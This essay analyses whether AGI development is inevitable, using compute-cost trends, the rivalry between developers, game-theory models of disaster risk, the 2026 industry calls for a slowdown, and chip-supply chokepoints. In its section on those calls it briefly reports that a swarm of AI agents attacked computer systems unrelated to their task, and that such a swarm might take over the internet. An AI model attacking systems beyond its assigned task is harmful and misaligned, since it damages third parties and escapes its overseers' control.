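Japan illustrates how pressure from other countries can push a country to adopt new technology. Its rulers severely restricted contact with foreigners for more than two centuries, and the country was at peace for most of that time. In 1853 the United States sent warships to demand that Japan open its ports. Within about fifty years Japan had railways, heavy industry and a modern navy. Its leaders chose to industrialise, but they had little choice, because they could see what was happening to weaker countries in Asia.

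Dafoe argues that how much control people have over technology depends largely on the scale considered. Voters, firms and officials in one country have many options over a few years, but over centuries, competition among many rivals removes most of the options that make a society weak. This pressure is weaker where there is less competition. A remote society can ignore what others invent, and a power with no serious rival can do so for a time. Rivals can also agree not to use a technology against one another, if each can check that the others are complying.

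The pressure to develop a technology also depends on what it does for its owner. Barnett and colleagues reserve their strongest claim for technologies that bring quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They use this condition to explain away the restraints on human cloning and nuclear energy. Drago objects that this is circular, because they infer whether a technology offers such advantages from whether people developed it.

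Avoiding the circle requires judging the advantage in advance, which seems possible for AGI. A country with cheap machines that did all cognitive work could have more scientists, engineers and military planners than any rival, so the advantage would probably be enormous. But this assumes that the country could control the machines. If AGI were likely to turn against its makers or escape their control, building it would be a disadvantage, and selection would eventually work against societies that built it. Selection would offer little protection, though, if the first such failure were a catastrophe for everyone. Governments also act on what they expect a technology to do, and they may be wrong.

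Selection explains the spread of a technology better than its invention, since a society can't gain from a machine that doesn't exist yet. Fear of a rival can explain invention, because it can lead governments to pay for the research, and rivalry among today's AI developers may well have a similar effect.

### Whether people can steer technology

Drago argues that people have steered technology before. Governments subsidised renewable energy when it was far more expensive than coal, and kept the industry going until it could compete. He thinks the AI industry resulted from similar choices. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when secrecy might have been more profitable, and donors funded OpenAI's start as a non-profit. He believes decisions like these brought general intelligence decades closer.

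If he is right, other decisions could have delayed it by decades. But Barnett and colleagues already accept that people can delay a technology. Subsidies for solar panels changed the order in which energy technologies became competitive without preventing any of them from existing. Drago mostly wants to change the order too, by developing AI that assists workers before AI that replaces them. He doesn't claim that this would make the second kind impossible to build, but he hopes people would have less reason to want it.

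Another objection is that small events can change history. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. A different officer might have passed the warning on, with terrible results. If single decisions can matter this much, and many of them accumulate over centuries, it is hard to believe that the course of technology is already fixed.

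A process can be unpredictable in detail but predictable in outcome. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller whose location after one hour can't be predicted, but who will certainly have arrived after five. Movable type had a similar history, in which chance affected when and where printing spread much more than whether it did. Chinese printers used movable type centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but it had less effect in China, partly because casting type for thousands of characters was so laborious. Printing still transformed Europe and eventually spread around the world.

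The Petrov case is still a problem for inevitability, because a nuclear war might have ended most technological development for a very long time, perhaps for good. This would not have refuted Bostrom's conjecture, which applies only if development continues, but AGI might never have been invented. Small events can matter in the long run if they can stop technological development altogether.

A deeper objection is that humanity could become better at coordinating. Barnett and colleagues treat civilisation as a group of rivals who follow their incentives and can't decide anything together. That may have been true so far, but it could change. States, international courts and arms treaties were all once new, and a civilisation that could make and enforce collective decisions could choose which technologies to develop. People developed past technologies without that ability, so those technologies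 are weak evidence about what such a civilisation would do.

An obvious objection is that humanity could take centuries to become that well coordinated, while AGI may be only years away. A halt could gain time, but just starting one would take a good deal of coordination. Governments would have to reach and maintain an agreement on this one technology while remaining rivals in almost everything else, though they wouldn't have to plan civilisation's whole technological future.

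## How falling costs bring AGI within reach of more developers

Without restrictions, the cost of building AGI falls because chips do more computing per dollar and better methods get the same result with less computing.

### The cost of a fixed capability

Suppose that each year a dollar buys h times as much computing, and that the computing needed to train a model with a given ability falls by a factor of a. The two gains multiply, so a training run that costs C today will cost

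C / (h × a)<sup>t</sup>

after t years. If h is 1.3 and a is 3, the cost falls by a factor of 3.9 each year, and by 3.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 900, over five years. A $100 million training run would then cost about $110,000. Few organisations can spend the first sum on a single run, but many small companies and university departments could find the second.

Hardware has recently improved faster than this. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, reported in November 2026 that AI chips' performance per dollar had grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, it grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. This three-year record is short and includes one big jump, but a longer comparison gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300,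 which went on sale in 2025, offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 from 2016, which is growth by a factor of about 1.5 a year. These figures use peak speeds from specification sheets, and chips in real use can be considerably slower.

The rate for methods is much less certain. The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study, described in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, whose estimates varied widely across dozens of statistical models. The figure covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists later estimates of 6, 16 and 20 times a year and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

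The range is so wide because companies seldom publish how much compute they used, which leaves few models to compare. GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, released a month earlier, with around a fifth of the training compute. Sustained for a year, that rate would give a 240-million-fold improvement. A comparison over a longer period is more informative. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 had five years before, but does far better on a test of general knowledge, which implies that training became 2 to 5 times more efficient each year.

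The table gives the cost, five years later, of a training run that costs $100 million today.

| Yearly gain from methods | Hardware gains 1.3 times a year | Hardware gains 1.49 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $840,000 | $430,000 |
| 3 times | $110,000 | $56,000 |
| 10 times | $270 | $140 |

The bottom row is hard to believe, and if costs fell 50-fold each year, the same run would cost about four cents. Whatever the rate is now, costs can't keep falling that fast for long at a fixed level of ability, because training a model to that level takes some minimum amount of computing. Even the middle row understates what a newcomer would spend, since it covers only the compute for one successful run, not staff, data or failed experiments.

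Finished models also get cheaper to use. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. Groups that can't afford a large training run can therefore still use the models it produces.

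### Repeating a capability and reaching a new one

All these rates describe how quickly models come to need less compute to repeat something an earlier model has already done. To estimate them, researchers pick a level of performance and track how much compute successive models needed to reach it. They can't do this for AGI because no AGI exists yet to provide a starting point.

Catching up is also easier than going first. A follower knows that the goal is attainable and can often use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with only 3% of the training compute. But the stronger model has to be trained first, and estimates of progress usually leave out the cost of training it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is explicitly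 about catching up, which may help explain why its figure is so high.

Suppose that the first AGI costs $100 billion to train and that the cost then falls by a factor of 3.9 each year. Another developer could match it for about $110 million after five years and about $120,000 after ten. Falling costs would therefore make it very hard to limit AGI to a few developers once it existed, but they are weaker evidence that anyone will build the first one.

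Efficiency gains also help developers at the frontier. Researchers define effective compute as physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so a company whose methods become three times as efficient can train as if it had three times as many chips. But nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires.

### How much progress comes from rising budgets

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Most of that growth came from higher spending, since training costs rose 3.5-fold a year, and cheaper chips supplied the rest. If methods improved threefold a year, rising budgets account for a little under half of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, better methods for about 40%, and cheaper chips for about 15%. If methods improved tenfold, the share due to budgets drops to about a third.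 According to a comment on the 2024 study published by MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, compute would remain the main source of progress while compute budgets grew at least fourfold a year, but algorithms could become the main source if investment slowed.

Spending can't grow at this rate for long. If the cost of a $1 billion training run grew 3.5-fold each year, it would exceed the world's annual output within ten years. Construction also takes time. Companies can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a large data centre takes a year or more to build and an advanced chip factory takes four or five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning and use. This would delay the first trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

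The leading companies' spending on computing hadn't slowed by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5 times a year. If the computing power used for a training run grows fivefold a year, its share of the supply doubles each year, which can't continue indefinitely.

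### A forecast with slower growth in compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a compute slowdown would affect AI progress. It measures progress by time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at software tasks that take people an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon of any model doubled about every seven months.

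Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute:

Y = F(AC)

Here C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the methods. The second equation, a standard one in the economics of research, describes how methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup>E<sup>λ</sup>

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. Because β is positive, each further 1% gain in efficiency takes more experimental compute than the last. Efficiency can therefore keep improving at a steady percentage rate only if E keeps growing, and in the long run it grows λ/β times as fast as E.

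Compute therefore contributes to progress both directly, through larger training runs, and indirectly, through experiments. Whitfill and colleagues also observe that compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and derive that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute. By their derivation, if the growth rate of compute halves, time horizons take twice as long to double.

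Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but use the same methods, so differences in their performance should come from compute alone. A single slope relating compute to time horizon (both on logarithmic scales) explained 91% of the variation, after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks. But the line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers don't regard the test as decisive.

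One forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. In that forecast, AI completes month-long software tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because less of the progress towards them happens before the slowdown. AGI is presumably more demanding than month-long software tasks, so it would be delayed even more.

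The forecast depends on the assumption that only experimental compute limits how fast methods improve. In the model, research labour makes no difference, whether people or AI systems do it. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster on fixed hardware. Whitfill and colleagues say that their results would hold only until such a process began.

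By late 2026 there was evidence against the strictest version of this assumption. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded that additional research labour had already made AI research about twice as fast without compute becoming the limit. He still thought it plausible that compute would hold research back later. The trend behind the model has also become less steady. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the doubling time was about 3.5 months for AI models released in 2024 and 2025. Unless growth in compute sped up to match, a factor outside the model contributed.

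### The acceleration in pretraining loss

A second challenge comes from data that OpenAI's chief scientist published in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The loss is the average of these values over many predictions. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect model would have a loss of zero.

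*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, examines OpenAI's tests of 13 models on code kept out of their training data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that the models gave to the correct continuation used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each doubling of compute reduces loss by less than the one before.

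This looks like evidence against a forecast of slowing progress, but the data don't show what caused the acceleration. Raschka would like to see the same results plotted against training compute, which OpenAI didn't provide. If OpenAI's new models used far more compute, the acceleration would fit the view that progress depends on spending.

Part of the acceleration may also be a recovery from a poor period. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using compute it already had. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the chart shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released nearly three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, mostly through later stages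 of training. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A sevenfold acceleration in loss therefore doesn't mean that AI progress as a whole sped up by the same amount.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* gives a similar explanation for a recent speed-up at Anthropic. On a broad index of capabilities, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic could have adopted the same training technique later, so its speed-up needn't mean that AI had begun to accelerate its own development.

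The loss data are good evidence that progress hadn't stalled by late 2026. But investment was growing rapidly the whole time, so we can't infer much from the data about what would happen if investment stopped growing.

### If investment dried up

If AI budgets stayed flat, cheaper chips would still multiply the compute that companies could buy by about 1.49 each year. OpenAI's compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate up to 2025, so in Whitfill and colleagues' model time horizons would also grow at that rate, doubling every 21 months instead of every seven. Going from tasks that take a working day to tasks that take a working month, a factor of about 20, would take seven and a half years instead of two and a half.

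That calculation allows for slower improvement in methods, which seems right because some of the best methods deliver their largest gains only in large training runs. The transformer, for example, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in experiments with 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) found that three improvements that work at any scale together reduced compute on a small model by a factor of only 3.5, whereas the largest advances can reduce compute by a factor of 10 to 50 or more at large scale. Developers with flat budgets would find fewer of these large-scale advances and gain less from those they had.

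Keeping training runs the same size may slow efficiency gains only modestly. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a company's methods become about 3.3 times as efficient in a year while its training runs triple in size. If the runs had stayed the same size, the methods would have become 2.5 times as efficient. If real figures are similar, and AI can do much of the research, methods could keep improving quickly on a flat budget.

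A collapse in spending would do more damage. If budgets fell by 90%, hardware improvement at the recent rate would take nearly six years to restore the lost compute. Second-hand chips might be cheap for a while, but hardware would probably improve more slowly, because sales of AI chips fund the development of new ones. A long slump could also make the field lose momentum, which is a separate reason progress might not resume.

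If budgets stayed flat, small organisations could soon afford today's frontier capabilities, while the frontier would advance perhaps a third as fast as it did up to 2025. Developers could still reach AGI at that pace. If AGI needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's largest training runs, chips getting cheaper at the recent rate would alone supply it in about 17 years. If methods also became twice as efficient each year, it would take a little over six years.

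## How competition and economic rewards keep development going

Falling costs let more organisations afford to develop AGI, but at least one of them also has to want to. People who call AGI inevitable usually expect competition to guarantee this, because if one developer stops, a rival will carry on and take the reward.

Developers sometimes use the prediction that AGI will be built anyway as a reason to race. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen even without him. He may be right, but it doesn't follow that he should take part, because another competitor may bring AGI forward and leave less time to make it safe. The prediction also partly fulfils itself if every developer acts on it.

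### Who is close enough to try

Training models at or near the frontier is the best sign that an organisation could build AGI. According to Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026), the contest in the United States is mainly between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also train their own models.

The three leading AI companies, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, are close in capability, so if any one of them gave up, the field would probably lose very little time. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October 2026, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and behind the joint leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

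China has dozens of AI developers, including giants such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered in June 2026 with a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul reports that by the end of the month it was among the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. But popularity there depends on price as well as ability, and a company that can train a good model cheaply may still be far from able to build AGI. Hardware is also unevenly distributed. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. All other countries share the remaining 18%, some of it in data centres that American companies run abroad.

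Epoch AI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) have both estimated how far behind the followers are. AISI's estimate, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), covers only cyberattacks. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so comparisons between open and closed models are a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States.

| Comparison | Period | Lag | Source |
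|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, general capability | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, general capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyberattacks | July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Mantell and Stewart |

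These figures depend partly on how analysts measure the lag. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a trailing model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leader. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that analysts can match the trailing model to the leading model with the next higher score, to the one with the next lower score, or to a smooth trend line, and each choice gives a different lag.

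The choice of test matters even more. In a British and American government test of hacking ability in July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Yet the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3% in October.

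The followers also depend partly on the leaders. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The American government is trying to stop this extraction and restrict chip exports, which could widen China's lag to as much as nine months, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

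### What a partial pause would gain

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The first estimate still looks accurate, since most measurements from 2026 are between four and seven months. The second is harder to check, because none of these comparisons covers the rest of the world. Open-weight models have probably shortened the time, since a company in any country can now start from a model that is only months behind the frontier. But training its successors takes experienced staff and a great many chips, and the largest training runs keep growing. A couple of years is still a reasonable guess, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

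Both estimates are of the time needed to catch up with the paused leader, and AGI could be delayed by longer than that. Suppose the leader would have needed D years to get from today's frontier to AGI. A follower arrives at today's frontier after L years and then advances at s times the leader's former speed. The pause then delays AGI by

L + D/s − D

years. If L is half a year and the follower is as fast as the leader was, the delay is half a year, whatever D is. If D is three years and the follower is only half as fast, the delay is three and a half years. Chinese developers have kept pace so far, but they have done it with American models to learn from. With the leader stopped, they would have to make the new discoveries themselves with much less computing power. An American pause could therefore gain considerably more than six months, though it would also hand the lead to China, which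 is why few American politicians would consider it.

### The arithmetic of many developers

The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will defy a stop. If there are n developers and each independently has a probability p of defying it, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

A stop to AGI development can be likely to fail even if each developer is likely to respect it. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of continuing, the chance that at least one continues is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. With 30 developers, it is about 96%.

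The result depends heavily on the assumption that developers decide independently. If all ten always make the same decision, the chance that at least one defies the stop is 10%. Most realistic cases are somewhere in between. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the political climate favours the stop, and each developer has a 2% chance of defying it if the climate is favourable and a 42% chance otherwise. Each developer's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance that at least one defies the stop is about 35%.

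Several things could lead developers to make the same decision. If the US and Chinese governments could each control all the companies in their own country, the ten developers would amount to two decision-makers. With an independent 10% chance of each going ahead, the chance that at least one did would be only 19%. Developers also see much of the same evidence, so a frightening accident could change all their minds at once. And many would stop only if their rivals did. A stop on those terms can last while everyone complies, but if one developer resumes work, the others are likely to follow.

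Coordination of this kind doesn't always need a treaty. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives the example that almost nobody eats sand. Nobody has to enforce this, because each person can see that eating sand is a bad idea. People also follow social norms, even ones they disagree with, because they fear disapproval.

Competition can give a developer more reason to continue when others stop. If nine of ten developers stop, the tenth has the whole market to itself. If exactly one of the ten always held out, and each was equally likely to be the one, each would have only a 10% chance of defying the stop. But the stop would fail every time, which is more often than if the developers decided independently.

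A developer that defies a stop may still fail to build AGI. If each defiant developer had a 50% chance of building AGI before somebody prevented it, the 65% in the independent case would fall to 40%.

### The size of the reward

The world produces more than $100 trillion of output a year, and roughly half of that goes to pay people for their work. A company whose machines took over work worth 1% of that pay could earn about $500 billion a year.

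Investors are spending on a similar scale. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that, by Bloomberg's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, which covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. Fortune puts 2026 capital spending at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. These total as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

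Spending on this scale creates pressure to keep developing AI, because the companies have to pay for the buildings whether or not AI keeps improving. But they use many of these data centres to run existing models for paying customers, and could keep doing so if training better ones were banned. The spending is therefore strong evidence that investors expect AI to be profitable, but weaker evidence that they would insist on AGI.

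A large reward also doesn't guarantee that people will pursue it. Grace points out that Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, and bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone, but nobody made a serious effort to develop penicillin as a drug until 1939. Economic forces may therefore be weaker than people assume, although AGI isn't neglected in this way.

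### Whether a dangerous machine is worth building

Grace's main objection is that it isn't in people's interest to build a technology they expect to be disastrous. People could make a machine that sprays filth in its owner's eyes, but there is no economic pressure to do so, and she thinks the same is true of AI that would probably destroy the world. On this view, the incentive to build AGI depends on what people believe about the risk.

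She illustrates this with a simple game between two players. Building costs one unit. If only one player builds, that player takes ten units from the other. If either builds, a disaster may occur, in which both players lose ten units and neither wins anything. The table gives one player's average result.

| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | My choice | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
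| 0% | Build | +9 | −1 |
| 0% | Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| 50% | Build | −1 | −6 |
| 50% | Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| 100% | Build | −11 | −11 |
| 100% | Hold back | 0 | −10 |

If building AGI carries no risk of disaster, the competition is an ordinary arms race, and each player does better by building whatever the rival does. If disaster is certain, building is always worse. When the risk is 50%, each player does best by copying the other, so both building and both holding back are stable outcomes.

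If the chance of disaster is p, building alone gives an average payoff of 9 − 20p, which is above zero only if p is below 45%. If the rival also builds, building gives −1 − 10p and holding back gives −10, so building is better whenever p is below 90%.

These numbers are invented, and human extinction would be far worse than losing a race. If a disaster counts as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, the first tipping point falls from 45% to about 8%. The second stays at 90%, because once the rival has built the machine, the danger exists whether or not a developer holds back, and holding back only adds the loss of the race. Fear of disaster can therefore make developers much more willing to stop together without making them willing to stop alone.

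Real developers seem to be in this position. Scher and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as predicting a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. In the version of the game with the larger disaster, a developer with that belief would do whatever its rival did, whether that was building or holding back.

The game leaves out the possibility that racing itself makes AI more dangerous. Grace also tried a model in which each player divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of any safety work helps the other side. In one example, unsafe AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival is racing as fast as it can. The other player should still put all its effort into safety and give up any chance of winning, because making the likely winner safer does more good. Grace warns that her models are flawed, and racing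 is the better choice under other plausible numbers, but the models are enough to refute the idea that a developer with a reckless rival must always speed up.

### Disagreement about the risk

One reply to Grace is that developers disagree about the risk, and the most optimistic one may decide for everyone. Suppose nine developers put the chance of disaster at 30% and a tenth puts it at 2%. With the larger disaster, the nine would hold back as long as everyone else did, but the tenth would build regardless. Seeing this, the nine would build too, because 30% is well below 90%.

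This problem is worse because people who think AGI is too dangerous to build tend not to start companies to build it. The people who run those companies are therefore likely to be more optimistic than the average expert, or more willing to gamble.

A company also earns revenue from each new model right away, while any catastrophe would come later and harm everyone. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its share offering set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor who believed the warning might still buy the shares, because one person's refusal would barely change the risk.

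The early gains could include better health as well as money. Grace notes that a delay that hardly matters to future generations could deprive people alive now of the chance to live much longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes that his father died of a disease a few years before there was a cure. Someone with that experience might accept a real risk of disaster to get new medicines sooner.

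The reply shows that some developers could rationally go on, but their beliefs could still change. Grace thinks people are easier to persuade than is often assumed. The median machine learning researcher in the surveys she cites already gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity. In the game, the outcome depends on whether new evidence would persuade the last few optimists. An argument that has failed to convince them for years may succeed after an accident.

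### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours. A few days earlier, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic had quit the industry and accused them of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

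Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

This is good evidence that rivals' decisions can change together. Four competitors who rarely agree changed their public position on the same day, after seeing the same events, and no treaty required them to. It is also evidence that companies don't ignore every risk for the sake of commercial rewards. Altman said later that month that OpenAI would delay its own share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", although the company was then reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

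But they were calling for a slower race, and Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting". He also wanted to keep America's lead, and his proposed limits on the speed of progress would need government support and agreement from other companies. The game predicts this behavior from people who worry about disaster but won't hold back alone.

Others were less worried. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported a split over the proposal within days, and President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that Basu describes as formalising self-regulation. Amodei called it only "a start". The same day, OpenAI announced products designed to make AI more capable and independent.

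In January 2026, Amodei called humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. That November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he supported legal limits on the speed of development but still called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. By then his company, Anthropic, had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

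The September calls are therefore better evidence that leading developers could agree on a delay than that they would accept a halt. They also came from American-owned companies, including London-based Google DeepMind. Chinese developers are only months behind, so they would have to slow down too, or the Americans would soon have a reason to speed up again.

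## How far control of the chip supply could hold AGI back

AI developers compete with one another, but nearly all of them rely on the same few chip suppliers. A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain controlled by so few firms that restricting them restricts everyone. If governments could ration AI chips at a chokepoint, they wouldn't have to persuade every developer to hold back.

### How an AI chip is made

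An AI chip starts as a design, usually from a company such as Nvidia that has no factory. Design takes great skill, but a large customer can do it in-house. Google designs its own AI chips, which are largely why it owned more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

A factory then uses light to print the design onto silicon. Finer patterns fit more transistors on a chip, and the finest need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. The most advanced cost more than $200 million each, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). ASML also had 98.7% of the 2024 market for the previous generation, immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Factories can use DUV machines to make "7 nanometre" chips by printing each layer in several passes. TSMC, the Taiwanese company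 that makes Nvidia's chips, began producing that generation in 2018 and has since reached 2 nanometres.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Packaging joins the memory and processor on a base with very dense wiring. The finished chips then go into servers in data centres.

The table shows the main suppliers at each stage and China's position, based on TrendForce, Epoch AI and CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026).

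| Stage | Main suppliers | China's position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | Huawei's best chip is about half as fast as one Nvidia first shipped in 2022 |
| EUV machines | ASML | A prototype that has made no working chips |
| Immersion DUV machines | ASML, with Nikon far behind | About five machines planned for the year |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Three to five years behind TSMC |
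| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Three to four years behind the leaders |
| Packaging | TSMC | Relatively strong, after decades of contract work |

EUV lithography is the clearest chokepoint. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* describes why it is so hard to copy. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and its maker, ASML, relies on 5,100 suppliers. The German company Zeiss makes the optics in a subsidiary that works only with ASML, which owns 24.9% of it. The industry formed its first EUV consortium in 1997, and commercial production of 5-nanometre chips came 23 years later, in 2020. Canon and Nikon, both experienced lithography companies, failed to produce a commercial EUV machine. ASML kept going partly because its biggest customers, TSMC, Intel and Samsung, invested in it and worked closely with its engineers.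 A competitor would therefore need its own suppliers, and chipmakers willing to put up with unreliable early machines.

Advanced chip fabrication and high-bandwidth memory production are chokepoints too, though companies in more than one country can do each. Data centres are a poor point of control because companies can build them almost anywhere with enough electricity.

### What American export controls achieved

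The United States has used these chokepoints against China, which gives some evidence of how effective they are. In 2019 it pressed the Dutch government to block the sale of an EUV machine, and China has not received one since. Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020. Later rules restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, many DUV machines and, from December 2024, HBM.

The effect on Chinese hardware has been large. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, equal in computing power to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei would then produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or at most 6% allowing for the margin of error.

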